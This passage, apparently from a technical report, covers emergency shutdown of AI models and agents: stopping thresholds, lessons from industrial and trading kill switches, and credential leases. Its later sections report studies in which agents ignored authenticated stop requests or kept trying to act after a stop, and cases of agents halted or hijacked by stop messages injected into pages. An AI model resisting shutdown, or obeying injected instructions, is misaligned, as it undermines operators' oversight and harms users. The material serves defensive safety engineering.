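*p* > (*c·d* + *R*) / (*h·d* + *R*)

With *h* = $400,000, *c* = $20,000, *d* = 2 and *R* = $30,000, the threshold is 70,000 / 830,000 ≈ 8%. The bank should stop the agent if it thinks there is at least a one-in-twelve chance that the alarm is real. Of the stops made at that threshold, about eleven in twelve will be false alarms, so managers should not treat a false alarm as a sign of bad judgement.

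The threshold depends on how long the bank needs to investigate. If it needs half an hour, the threshold rises to 17%, because waiting does less harm and the restart costs the same. If it needs ten hours, the threshold falls to about 6%.

The rule rests on several assumptions:

- A stop ends the harm immediately, and the harm and the cost of the stop both grow at a steady rate.
- The investigation takes equally long either way. In practice a stop may slow it down, because engineers can no longer watch the fault as it happens.
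- All the costs are in the same unit and include other people's losses. A bank that leaves out its customers' losses from the errors will set *h* too low and stop too late. If it leaves out what the stop costs them, it will set *c* too low and stop too readily.
- The operator cares only about average outcomes. One that particularly wants to avoid a disaster should use a lower threshold.
- There are only two choices, a full stop or no stop.

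An operator can calculate thresholds for its most likely alarms in advance and put them in the response plan, so that nobody has to estimate them during an incident. Past alarms give a rough value for *p*. If three of the last 40 similar alarms were real, *p* is about 7.5%, which is close enough to the bank's threshold that a stop is easy to defend. New kinds of failure have no such record, so *p* is largely a guess.

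### Why irreversible harm lowers the threshold

The value of *h* should include only losses that nobody can recover. If the bank can get back three quarters of the misdirected money, *h* falls to $100,000 and the threshold rises from 8% to 30%.

The threshold falls much further when lives are at risk. Suppose stopping the pharmacy chatbot costs the same as stopping the bank's agent, and that if the alarm is real, there is a 10% chance that a child will die within the two hours. If the operator treats a death as a $100 million loss, as in the model scale, the expected harm is $10 million and the threshold is 70,000 / 10,030,000, or about 0.7%. This figure depends heavily on the value placed on a life. At $10 million per death, the rate Wisakanto and colleagues use, it would be about 7%.

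Irreversibility also matters when the numbers are very uncertain. An operator that stops a system can usually restart it when it knows more, but if it waits, the harm may become permanent.

### When stopping the model causes harm

Stopping a model can cause irreversible harm too. Hospitals, companies and individual users may depend on it, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that in some industries a shutdown could lead to deaths or large economic losses. They note that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, both before many other products depended on them. They worry that companies will be more hesitant to withdraw models as those models become part of other systems.

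In the stopping rule, this increases *c*. If customers' losses raise the bank's *c* from $20,000 to $200,000 an hour, the threshold rises from 8% to 52%. This is a reason not to stop some systems on weak evidence. But the operator and its customers can reduce *c* by preparing for stops.

**Narrower measures** often help most. Suppose the bank can block payments to new recipients, which prevents 90% of the harm, costs $2,000 an hour and takes $1,000 to undo. The block is worthwhile if *p* is above about 0.7%. Stopping the whole agent as well would prevent only the remaining 10%, so it is worthwhile only if *p* is above about 60%. If the block prevents only half the harm, the threshold for a full stop drops to 15%. These figures support O'Brien and colleagues' advice to set a low threshold for gentle measures and a high one for drastic measures, but the threshold for a full stop depends heavily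 on how much harm the block prevents, which has to be tested.

An operator can also exempt customers who can't safely lose the service, but those customers remain exposed to the fault. For a hospital, a wrong answer may be worse than none. In the invented night-time case, the automatic limit doesn't apply to essential users, so about 15% of their requests keep getting unrelated answers until the team lead shuts the model down.

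**Fallback systems** include an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and safety-critical customers agree on them in advance and write them into contracts. They caution that in some areas limiting the use of AI may be safer than relying on a fallback. Staff who have not sorted a hospital's messages by hand for two years may not be able to take over at short notice. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, argues that organisations need their own plan for a shutdown, which legislation could make more likely. Preparation can also make a shutdown more likely. Gruetzemacher argues that decision-makers are readier to authorise one when they know that society can manage the damage.

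**Notice** gives customers time to switch. O'Brien and colleagues suggest contacting safety-critical customers first, then other businesses and then individual subscribers. But delaying a stop to warn customers can increase the harm, and a warning may alert an attacker. If the bank is 50% sure that the alarm is real, waiting 15 minutes to warn customers adds $50,000 to the expected harm. For a serious incident, the operator should usually send the notice as it stops the system, with instructions for the fallback.

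A contract that guarantees uptime puts pressure on the operator to restart too early, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies. They also suggest agreeing on refund terms in advance, so that an argument about money doesn't delay the decision.

### What AI developers have published

OpenAI has published more than most about stopping its own research. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, its rule on pausing after 30 minutes covers reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its Sol model. The company extended the rule to all tool use by its Astra model after finding in August 2026 that Astra might have critical cybersecurity capabilities.

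OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds once staff decide to stop a research job. The alert and the decision can together take up to an hour, so faster decisions would save far more time than a faster shutdown. For some risks, the monitors can pause a job without waiting for a person, according to *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

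In September 2026, OpenAI released six reports of worrying model behaviour and introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* explains which cases the company will disclose and what each report will contain. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. A similar requirement would suit the restart of a public model.

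An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to keeping a Responsible Scaling Officer, letting staff report breaches anonymously, and developing internal procedures for incidents. Anthropic has also published a framework for managing catastrophic risks, as California's SB 53 requires.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' policies and lists conditions for halting deployment among their shared features. These conditions concern dangerous capabilities that appear before the developer has protections ready, so they are of limited use to someone deciding whether a customer's complaint justifies a stop. Developers have also agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates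 AI companies on safety, found the details of this arrangement unclear.

Developers have published much less about models that already serve customers. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says its public services have procedures for emergencies and for taking a model down, but the report doesn't include severity levels, deadlines or decision-makers. No major developer appears to have published a severity scale with harm criteria for its public models, the role of the person who can suspend a model at night, or the conditions for restarting it. A hospital that wants to know how much notice it would get before a model is suspended has to ask for that in its contract.

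## Emergency stop rules from machinery and financial trading

Machine designers, chemical engineers and financial regulators have had detailed rules for emergency stops for years. An AI operator can adopt some of these rules almost unchanged, but others need rewriting because an AI service runs in many places at once, has effects outside the operator's control and serves people who depend on it.

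### The red button on a machine

The rules for the red button on a factory machine come from ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an international standard better known by its number, ISO 13850. It covers all machines except hand-held ones and those where a stop would not reduce the risk. These are its main requirements:

- A person can trigger the stop with a single action, at any time and in any operating mode.
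- The stop overrides all other functions, but must not interfere with protective ones such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people.
- It stays in force until a person deliberately resets it. Until then, no start command works on whatever it stopped.
- Resetting it does not start the machine.
- Nobody should have to consider the consequences before pressing the button.

The rule that resetting a stop must not restart the machine matters because people go near stopped machines. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes an accident in which a worker cleaned the reflector of a light sensor while a robot was in automatic mode. Cleaning the reflector caused the sensor to signal the robot to resume its programmed path, and the robot struck the worker. A stop that ends by itself creates the same danger, although this case involved a sensor rather than a stop button. Software can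 also resume by itself, because cloud platforms often restart crashed programs automatically.

China's national version of the standard, SAC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), allows people to release the stop only at the device that triggered it. The machine's instructions must also require staff to inspect the machine first and find out why someone pressed the button. An AI operator could similarly require whoever lifts a stop to open the original alert and record its cause.

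Each emergency stop button normally stops the whole machine. Designers may divide a machine into sections with separate buttons if stopping everything would create new hazards or disrupt production unnecessarily. Each button must then show what it stops, preferably with a picture, because a person in a hurry may not read a label. Buttons that stop different sections should not be close together, and pressing one must not disable another. These rules are also good advice for a control panel with one button that stops the payments agent and another that stops every model the company runs.

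ISO also forbids designers from using an emergency stop as a substitute for guards and other safeguards. By the same logic, a good emergency stop doesn't justify giving an agent permissions it doesn't need.

### Cutting the power or stopping under control

IEC 60204-1, a companion standard on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. The table follows the summary in *Stop Categories*, a manual page from the robot maker Universal Robots, and adds a counterpart for an AI agent.

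| Category | Machine | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power at once | Kill every process and revoke every credential at once |
| 1 | Stop under control, then cut the power | Refuse new tasks, finish or undo the current step within a time limit, then kill the processes and revoke the credentials |
| 2 | Stop under control and keep the power on | Pause the agent, but keep its memory and credentials |

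A category 0 stop is the simplest, but it can itself cause damage. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a robot may leave its programmed path in a category 0 stop because each joint brakes as fast as it can, but it stays on the path in a category 1 stop. ISO notes that some equipment, such as a magnetic chuck, may have to keep running during a stop. The chuck holds a workpiece in place by magnetism, so if it lost power it could release a spinning piece of metal. The agent moving patient records between databases needs a category 1 stop because stopping it abruptly could also cause damage.

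Category 1 has a different weakness, which is that it relies on the control system to bring the machine to rest. Universal Robots uses category 0 when the safety-related parts of the control system have a fault. An operator that suspects the agent itself should likewise not rely on it to undo the current step. Separate software should do that, and the agent must not be able to extend the time limit. The bank's payment agent in the previous section could do $400,000 of harm an hour, so a two-minute orderly stop risks at most about $13,000. That risk is justified only if half-finished payments would cost more.

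ISO allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop. *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor maker wenglor, also rules out category 2 when there is danger. Category 2 leaves the machine powered, so it can move again. Similarly, a paused agent that still has its credentials can resume after one mistaken command. The "session quarantine" in TechTarget's guide, which pauses a single task, is close to category 2. It suits an alarm that is probably false, but it should not be the only stop available.

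### Automatic safety systems in chemical plants

An emergency stop button works only if somebody sees the danger in time, so refineries and chemical plants also use **safety instrumented systems**. Feldgoise and colleagues cite these as an example of a widely deployed and standardised emergency shutdown. Each has a sensor that detects a dangerous condition, a logic unit that determines whether to act, and an actuator, such as a valve, that puts the plant into a safe state.

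These parts should be independent of the plant's normal controls. Suppose the normal controls keep a reactor at 150°C by adjusting the flow of an ingredient, and their temperature sensor gets stuck at 150. The controls will keep adding the ingredient while the reactor overheats. An alarm that used the same sensor would also read 150 and stay silent. A second sensor with its own logic unit and its own valve can still cut off the flow.

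The system should also fail towards the safe state. In a common design, air pressure holds a valve open against a spring. If the power fails, a wire breaks or the air leaks out, the spring closes the valve. Most faults then stop the plant instead of silently removing its protection. (Some faults remain hidden, such as a valve that has rusted open, so engineers have to test the system regularly.)

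An AI version might track how much money an agent sends. The sensor would read the bank's records rather than the agent's own account. The logic unit would apply a fixed limit that the agent can't change, and the actuator would be the service that issues the agent's credentials. To make the system fail safe, the operator could have the credentials expire every few minutes unless the monitor renews them.

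The price of failing safe is more false alarms, because a broken sensor can shut down a healthy plant. Engineers often reduce this problem by installing three sensors and acting when any two agree. If each sensor independently misses a danger with probability *q*, the group misses it only when at least two do, which has probability

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³

With *q* = 10%, this is 2.8%. The same formula applies to false alarms, so voting reduces both kinds of error. But three AI monitors built on the same language model will tend to miss the same things. If they always fail together, the group still misses 10% of dangers, so the two extra monitors add nothing.

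The bigger limitation is that chatbot answers have no equivalent of a chemical plant's temperature or pressure, which can be checked against known safe limits. An AI operator can count an agent's payments and deleted files and measure the data leaving its network, but no simple sensor detects a wrong dose in a fluent medical answer. Automatic stops are therefore easier to build for agents' actions than for chatbots' answers.

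### Kill functions in financial trading

Trading software can send thousands of orders before anyone has read an alarm, so its regulators have dealt with a problem more like the one AI agents pose than factory regulators have.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually called RTS 6, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a **kill functionality**, which means they can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they use. A firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order, which lets it cancel one faulty algorithm's orders without cancelling the others.

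ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can combine several switches and procedures instead of using one button, provided that a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders or any subset at once. This is a realistic standard for an AI operator whose models run on several companies' clouds.

A kill function cancels only unfilled orders. If faulty software has already bought a million shares, the firm still owns them after the stop. RTS 6 therefore also requires firms to have a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down without creating disorderly trading. AI operators need a similar plan for whatever an agent has already done, such as sending payments or starting other programs.

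RTS 6 also requires that compliance staff at all times have direct access to the kill function or be able to contact someone who does. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk team must watch the trading live, and alerts must arrive within five seconds of an event. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) adds that the head of a trading desk is not independent of its traders. By the same standard, the manager responsible for a product's sales at an AI company would not count as independent.

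A lot of trading can happen in the five seconds before an alert, so RTS 6 also requires automatic limits. Firms must block orders that are too large or too far from a set price. After a strategy has repeated a set number of times, the trading system must shut off automatically until a designated staff member turns it back on. Each year, firms must check that their controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. This test is worth copying for AI systems, because a runaway agent may flood the system that is supposed to stop it.

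The American market access rule, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), focuses on prevention. Brokers must have controls designed to reject an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, has an abnormal price or size, or looks like a duplicate. With narrow exceptions, these controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

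The AI equivalent is to check each of an agent's actions before it takes effect, using software the agent can't alter. This is usually better than a fast stop, because a blocked payment doesn't have to be reversed. But a rule requiring such checks doesn't guarantee that they work. One was already in force when runaway software caused huge losses at the broker Knight Capital in 2012. FINRA, which oversees US brokers, reports in *Market Access Rule* that some firms rely on vendors' controls without understanding how they work.

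### Halting the whole market

US exchanges also halt all share trading when the S&P 500 index falls far enough in a day. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's investor guide *Stock market circuit breakers* gives three thresholds, measured from the previous day's close:

| Fall | Effect |
|---|---|
| 7% | Trading stops for 15 minutes, unless the fall comes at or after 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | The same |
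| 20% | Trading stops for the rest of the day |

Trading in a single stock can pause before any wider halt. If the stock's price reaches the edge of a set band around its average over the previous five minutes and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in it pauses for five minutes.

Exchanges halt trading automatically when prices fall past a public threshold, whatever the cause. Because the halt is automatic, nobody has to defend the decision while other people are losing money. An AI operator could similarly pause any agent that has deleted 1,000 files in a minute, without first finding out why.

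One problem with copying these halts directly is that their starting point moves every day. A market that fell 6% a day for ten days would lose 46% of its value without triggering a halt. A harm alarm has the same weakness if staff keep updating its baseline.

Trading also resumes after 15 minutes even if nobody has found the cause, which ISO would not allow for a machine. This makes sense for a market because a pause gives investors time to think and there may be no fault to repair. An AI operator could reasonably let a throttle expire after a surge in traffic. But if an agent has deleted the wrong files, waiting 15 minutes won't fix that, so a person should have to approve the restart.

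### What has to change for an AI service

Rules for resetting a stop and limits applied to actions before they take effect both apply to AI with little change, but rules that assume a single machine in one place do not.

Cutting a machine's power usually stops all of it, but an AI service may run as hundreds of copies, and a stop command can fail to reach some of them. Suppose the command has a 99.5% chance of reaching each of 200 copies, and that failures are independent. The chance that all 200 stop is 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 37%. A single human action can still trigger the stop, but the operator needs a complete list of the copies and confirmation from each one. Trading firms are a better model than factories because they have to trace and cancel orders held on other companies' computers.

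The stopping rule in the previous section compares the harm of waiting with the harm of stopping. An operator can follow it and still meet ISO's rule that nobody should have to weigh the consequences before pressing the button, by making that comparison in advance. A factory's designers can make the button safe to press because they know what the machine is connected to. An AI operator has to find out who depends on its service and prepare a safe state for each important use. If a hospital's safe state is a message queue that nurses read, the stop button meets ISO's standard only when enough nurses are on shift. Systems that enter their safe state when a component fails need the same preparation, because a broken monitor can shut down a service while people are relying on it.

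Unlike machines, traders sometimes look for ways around safety systems. ESMA says traders should not be able to override a firm's hard limits or evade them by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. Firms should therefore apply size limits to the original order as well as to each piece. An AI agent with a limit of $10,000 per payment could send $1 million in 100 payments, either by mistake or because it had learned that larger payments fail. It also needs a limit on the total, and it should have no access to the settings for either limit.

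## Building the stop path for a hosted model and its agents

A stop command for a hosted model has to pass through several layers of technology, which different companies may control. Feldgoise and colleagues call these layers **intervention levels**, and the parties who can carry out a stop at each one **intervention owners**. Whoever orders a stop may have to answer four questions:

- Where does the incident come from?
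- Which measure, or combination of measures, would halt it with the least disruption?
- Who owns that measure, and how can they be reached?
- How will anyone verify that it worked?

An operator can answer most of this in advance for its own service. The table gives example answers for an invented company that runs agents on rented cloud machines.

| Step | Level and usual owner | What goes in | What comes out | Commonly left running |
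|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Refuse new requests | Gateway: the operator, and any cloud platform that resells the model | A rule that blocks the model | An error for every new request | Requests already accepted |
| 2. End inference | Model servers: the operator | A command to cancel answers and unload the model | Zero active answers on every server | Tools the model has already called |
| 3. End agent loops | Harness: the operator or a customer | A list of agents, sub-agents, queues and timers | An exit notice for each | Jobs that other systems have accepted |
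| 4. Revoke credentials | Identity: whoever issued each key | The agent's keys and all keys derived from them | A refusal when someone tries an old key | Tools that remember an earlier approval |
| 5. Close network access | Network: the operator or cloud provider | A rule that blocks traffic both ways | No open connections | Work on outside machines |
| 6. Settle half-finished actions | Records: whoever runs the system the agent was changing | The log of actions | A final state for each action | Actions with an unknown outcome |

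Cutting power to chips or a data centre is a lower level still, and usually somebody else controls it.

The steps follow the path of a request, but they can overlap. In a level 5 stop, a single command should start the first five together. In a controlled stop, steps 4 and 5 come slightly later because the agent or separate software needs a short time to finish or undo the action in progress.

### Refusing requests and ending inference

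Responders can block a model at a gateway in seconds, but a model that several clouds resell has several gateways. Overnight batch jobs and the company's internal tools may also reach the servers by another route. Responders should therefore count active requests at the inference servers, because requests may still be running or arriving by other routes after traffic through one gateway stops.

Stopping inference prevents the agent from making new decisions. The stop command has to set the permitted number of model copies to zero, because cloud platforms often restart processes that are killed.

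An agent may also keep running on a different model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 widely used agent products and found that nine explicitly let users choose among several companies' models. An operator can set up such a product to switch automatically when one model stops responding. This helps in an ordinary outage, but it means steps 1 and 2 may stop the model without stopping the agent.

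### Ending agent loops, sub-agents and scheduled jobs

Software for building agents usually comes with a cancel function, but an action can still take effect after the function reports success. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks, including LangGraph, CrewAI and OpenAI's Agents SDK. The tests used small fixed programs instead of language models, and each program logged when a tool's action took effect. In all six frameworks, at least one kind of tool could complete its action after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. Often the framework had only stopped waiting for the tool, which was still running on a separate thread.

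Pausing has a similar gap. Five of the frameworks can pause a run until a person approves a sensitive action, but in all five, another action in the same step could go ahead during the pause. In 1,000 random workflows that Khan generated in LangGraph, all 577 actions that shared a step with the pause went ahead, and none of the 694 scheduled for later did. Live models triggered this gap in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, they made changes one at a time, so the gap may rarely matter in everyday use.

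Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through before taking effect. It blocked every failure in the tests and added about a millisecond to each change. It works only if no action can bypass it, which the operator must ensure for each tool.

Work that has left the operator's machines is harder to stop. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give an example in which an agent queues a message and makes a reservation with an outside provider. The operator then gets confirmation that the task is cancelled, revokes the agent's token and sees the agent's process exit. All three signals are accurate, but the message is still in the queue, and a remote worker can still act on the reservation.

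The harness should therefore record every sub-agent, timer and queued job when it creates them, because responders will struggle to reconstruct the list during an incident. Some sub-agents may be working for both the stopped task and another task. Killing such a sub-agent would interrupt legitimate work, but leaving it running could let the stopped task continue. Zhu and Wang solve this by letting the sub-agent continue only under a permission that does not depend on the stopped task.

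### Revoking credentials and closing the network

Revoking an agent's key achieves little if its sub-agents have their own keys. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a scheme for a contractual "legal kill switch" in which revoking a credential also cancels every credential derived from it, directly or indirectly.

Each agent also needs its own identity, so that responders can cut off one without disconnecting the rest. *Optional Traps* (2026) tested this with a decoy credential that no legitimate agent should need. Three attacking agents used the decoy and lost access 39 to 59 seconds after it appeared. The gateway refused their 58 later requests, while other agents kept working. In another run, the system also cut off a legitimate agent that used the decoy even though it already had the right key. An automatic rule like this is fine for suspending one agent, but a single false alarm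 should not be able to suspend them all.

Closing the network limits the damage from credentials that nobody remembered to revoke. Firewall rules often block new connections but leave existing ones open, so responders have to drop those as well. The control should also run on separate equipment. NVIDIA's Sentry hardware design monitors agents from outside the machine they run on. According to the company, Sentry can isolate an agent within milliseconds if it tries to leave its permitted area.

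Responders need a separate way to reach the stop controls. If their control panel uses the network they are about to close, or the login service whose keys they are about to revoke, step 5 may lock them out before they can carry out step 6.

### Settling half-finished actions

After the first five steps, someone has to go through the log and mark each action as done, not done or unknown. The unknown ones take the most work. If an agent sent a payment and stopped before the bank replied, only the bank's records show whether the money moved.

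Restarting the agent at this point can repeat actions it has already completed. Khan found that this happened when a paused run was resumed in LangGraph, and such a repeat could pay a supplier twice. The usual protection is to give every action a unique number so that the receiving system can reject duplicates. The software that settles actions also needs its own credentials, because the stop has revoked the agent's.

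Responsibility for this work should be clear in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns it to whoever controls the environment where the agent runs, which may be the company that deploys the agent, the platform provider or both.

### Permissions that expire unless renewed

Revocation depends on a message reaching everyone who accepts the credential. A safer design makes permissions expire by themselves, so that the operator stops an agent by declining to renew them. Engineers call such a permission a **lease**. With a lease of *T* seconds, the logic is short:

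```
Issuer, when an agent asks to renew:
    if the agent or any agent above it is on the stop list: refuse
    otherwise: issue a permission that expires at now + T

Tool, before every action:
    if the permission is missing, forged or expired: refuse
    otherwise: carry out the action

Harness, every T/4 seconds:
    ask the issuer to renew
```

An agent that loses contact with the issuer cannot start new actions after *T* seconds, plus or minus any difference between the clocks. An action that a tool has already accepted may still finish later.

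*T* limits the damage. The bank's payment agent from the earlier example could do $400,000 of harm an hour. After the bank stopped renewing, the agent could do at most about $6,700 of harm with a 60-second lease, but the full $400,000 with a one-hour credential. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) expresses the same relationship in actions, noting that an agent that performs 100 actions a second can perform 6,000 unauthorised ones in 60 seconds. A delay can therefore matter much more with an agent than with a human user.

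Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, built a version in which a parent agent issues a signed "heartbeat" every few seconds. Tools accept a sub-agent's request only if it comes with a recent heartbeat from the parent. They can check this with a stored public key and their own clock, so the stop works even if the network to the issuer is down. The longest a sub-agent can keep working after its parent stops is

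maximum heartbeat age + heartbeat interval + clock error

With a maximum heartbeat age of 30 seconds and an interval of 10 seconds, this window is 40 seconds if the clocks agree, and Deochake measured 39.2 seconds. The interval adds to the window because tools measure age in whole periods, so they accept a heartbeat until the end of its last period. If a tool's clock runs 30 seconds slow, the window grows to 70 seconds.

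Deochake also killed the parent of five working agents. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds of the test, and could have continued for almost an hour. With heartbeats on a shorter setting, the agents made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. In a four-level hierarchy of 49 agents, all 48 below the root lost access within 16 seconds. Chained permissions need a test like this because the delays would add up if each level could grant a fresh *T* seconds.

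Leases can be very short. *Nexus* (2026) used five-second leases for the directory entries that route work to machines, and unrenewed entries disappeared after 5.0 to 5.3 seconds. Lease lengths can also vary with risk. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) limits extra permissions to 60 minutes for reading data and 20 minutes for changing it. Both limits are too long for an emergency stop unless the issuer can also withdraw the permission early, which this design allows.

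A permission can also expire after a set number of uses, which protects against very fast agents. In Parakhin's simulation, an agent with a limit of 50 uses performed 50 unauthorised actions after revocation, compared with 6,000 under a 60-second lease. The limit applies to each permission separately, so 20 agents with 50 uses each could still perform 1,000 actions.

### Comparing leases with a stop flag

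Many operators use a simpler method, a central flag that each agent's harness reads every few seconds. If the flag is set to "stop", the harness ends the loop. This is easy to build and gives the agent a chance to finish its current step.

| Situation | Flag read every 10 seconds | 60-second lease |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | Stops within 10 seconds | Stops within 60 seconds |
| A sub-agent's code never reads the flag | Keeps running | Stops within 60 seconds |
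| Somebody has copied the agent's key | The key keeps working | The key stops working within 60 seconds |
| The central service fails | Depends on the code | Every agent stops within 60 seconds |

The flag is faster when everything works, but it relies on the software the operator is trying to stop. The lease relies instead on the issuer and the tools. An operator can reasonably use both, with the flag for an orderly stop and the lease in case the flag fails.

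### When the flag service itself fails

If an agent continues when it can't read the flag, anyone who can block the flag service can disable the emergency stop, and an incident that damages the network may disable it by accident. If the agent stops at once, a brief fault in one small service halts every agent the company runs.

A grace period is a sensible compromise. The agent continues for a fixed time on its last confirmed permission and then stops, so the permission is in effect a lease that the harness enforces. The period can be a few seconds for payments and deletions, and several minutes for reading documents.

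Renewing early prevents most false stops. Suppose 1,000 agents have 60-second leases and each renewal attempt has an independent 1% chance of failing. If agents try every 30 seconds, they get one attempt before the lease expires, so about 28,800 false stops occur each day (1,000 agents × 2,880 attempts × 1%). If they try every 15 seconds, they get three attempts, and the number falls to about six. An issuer outage of more than a minute would still stop all 1,000 agents, so the issuer should run in more than one place.

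Deochake's simulation gave a similar result. When the network lost 10% of heartbeats, tools refused 0.15% of legitimate requests. Issuing some heartbeats in advance cut this to 0.01%, but agents that already hold heartbeats can also keep working after a stop.

The service must keep its stop list in persistent storage, or a restart will erase the list and allow stopped agents to resume. A stop also must not wait for every agent to confirm it. Parakhin points out that if a single agent is offline, that kind of revocation can hang, or go ahead without taking effect on that agent.

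### Why the stop must not depend on the model's cooperation

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it to stop, which often works, but not reliably enough for an emergency. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of agents at work and examined how models responded. It tested seven models on 150 tasks or sessions, with six versions of the request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests in total. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator.

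| Tasks | Did not comply, all models | Highest rate for one model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 0.8% | 3.6% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 11.7% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |
| SWE-chat (real developers' sessions) | 1.4% | 6.1% (Qwen 3.8 27B) |

GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did best, with non-compliance rates of 0.3% or less on all three, but no model complied every time. Agents' common reasons for not complying included doubt about who had sent the request and wanting to finish the task. On SWE-chat, 61% of the non-compliant responses came after the agent had confirmed that the request was genuine, so better authentication would not have prevented them.

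Small failure rates matter when many agents run at once. If each of 50 agents has a 3.6% chance of not stopping, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 stop is 0.964⁵⁰ ≈ 16%.

Without signatures, Fable 5's rate on Terminal-Bench rose from 0% to 23%, and Qwen's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Biyani and colleagues also hid unauthorised stop requests in files and query results, where the agent should have ignored them. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of 32, while Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none. Training agents to obey every stop request would therefore make them easy for outsiders to disable. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had copied its owner's display name.

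These tests covered only software work and recorded only how agents responded to a request that had already arrived. They didn't test whether an agent would try to prevent the request, or how agents with harmful goals of their own behave. The results are best read as evidence about ordinary agents with unfinished work.

People who don't control an agent have fewer ways to stop it. A website owner can't revoke a malicious agent's credentials, but can put a message on the page telling it to stop. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests this approach with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. The researchers gave web agents 550 malicious prompts across eight kinds of harm and placed a stop message on the second page each agent opened. A run counted as a success if the agent halted as soon as it met the message. Runs in which the agent had already refused the task on its own did not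 count.

| Type of message | Halted malicious agents | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No message | | 78.7% |
| Text chosen by an automatic search for persuasive messages | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Text optimised against a different model | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The success rates are averages across models and types of agent. The best combination reached 98%, but Gemma 4 averaged only 9%. Real rates would probably be lower, because every agent in the test was certain to see the message. The last column comes from 250 harmless tasks that Lee and colleagues ran on one model, GPT-5.2. The messages that were best at halting malicious agents also disrupted most of the legitimate ones. Operators have better options, but a website owner might still put one of these messages on a page where misuse would do the most damage, such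 as a bulk download of customer records.

Newer models have since overtaken all of these and may comply more or less often, but the case for an outside control doesn't depend on the exact compliance rate. In one of Deochake's tests, an agent kept trying to work after the stop, and the tools rejected all ten attempts because it had no fresh heartbeat. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* also recommends putting the control outside the harness, where the agent can't override it. The operator can still send the agent a signed request first to let it finish tidily, but the outside stop should follow on a timer whatever the agent replies.

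### Protecting the stop control

Attackers may target an emergency stop because anyone who can trigger it can shut down the service. A competitor or extortionist might want to do this, as might a burglar who needs to disable a monitoring agent. But if the operator makes the stop hard to use, it may fail in a real emergency.

The best protection against a stolen stop credential is to let it stop systems and do nothing else. A thief could then cause an outage but couldn't restart an agent, change its settings or read its data. Every use should immediately alert several people, including some outside the team that runs the service. Responders should log in with a physical security key, and a sealed spare should work when the company's normal login service is down. No agent should be able to reach the stop credentials, the stop list or the software that enforces it.

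The stop also has to preserve evidence. Killing a process erases its memory, so the harness should continuously copy its logs to storage that agents can add to but not change. The operator should unload the model's weights from the servers and keep an exact, encrypted copy of that version. Without that copy, investigators can't reproduce the fault and may be unable to tell whether somebody tampered with the model.

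### Proving that the stop worked

A control panel that shows "stopped" may only be reporting that it sent the command. Zhu and Wang list what the usual signals prove:

| Signal | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Reply to a cancellation | The service received or attempted the cancellation | Whether the work and its sub-tasks have ended |
| Process exit | One process has ended | Remote tasks, queues, timers and credentials |
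| Token revocation | The issuer no longer accepts that token | Derived tokens, remembered approvals and accepted jobs |
| One provider reports no remaining work | Nothing is pending there | Messages on their way from another provider |

They propose three verdicts. A task is *stopped* if every system on the list has blocked the old permission and accounted for its pending work. It is *not stopped* if anyone finds live work. Otherwise it is *indeterminate*, and it stays so however long passes without news. In a small trial of their software, a scheduled action still went through in tests that only cancelled the task, but was rejected in tests that also blocked the old permission at the receiving system.

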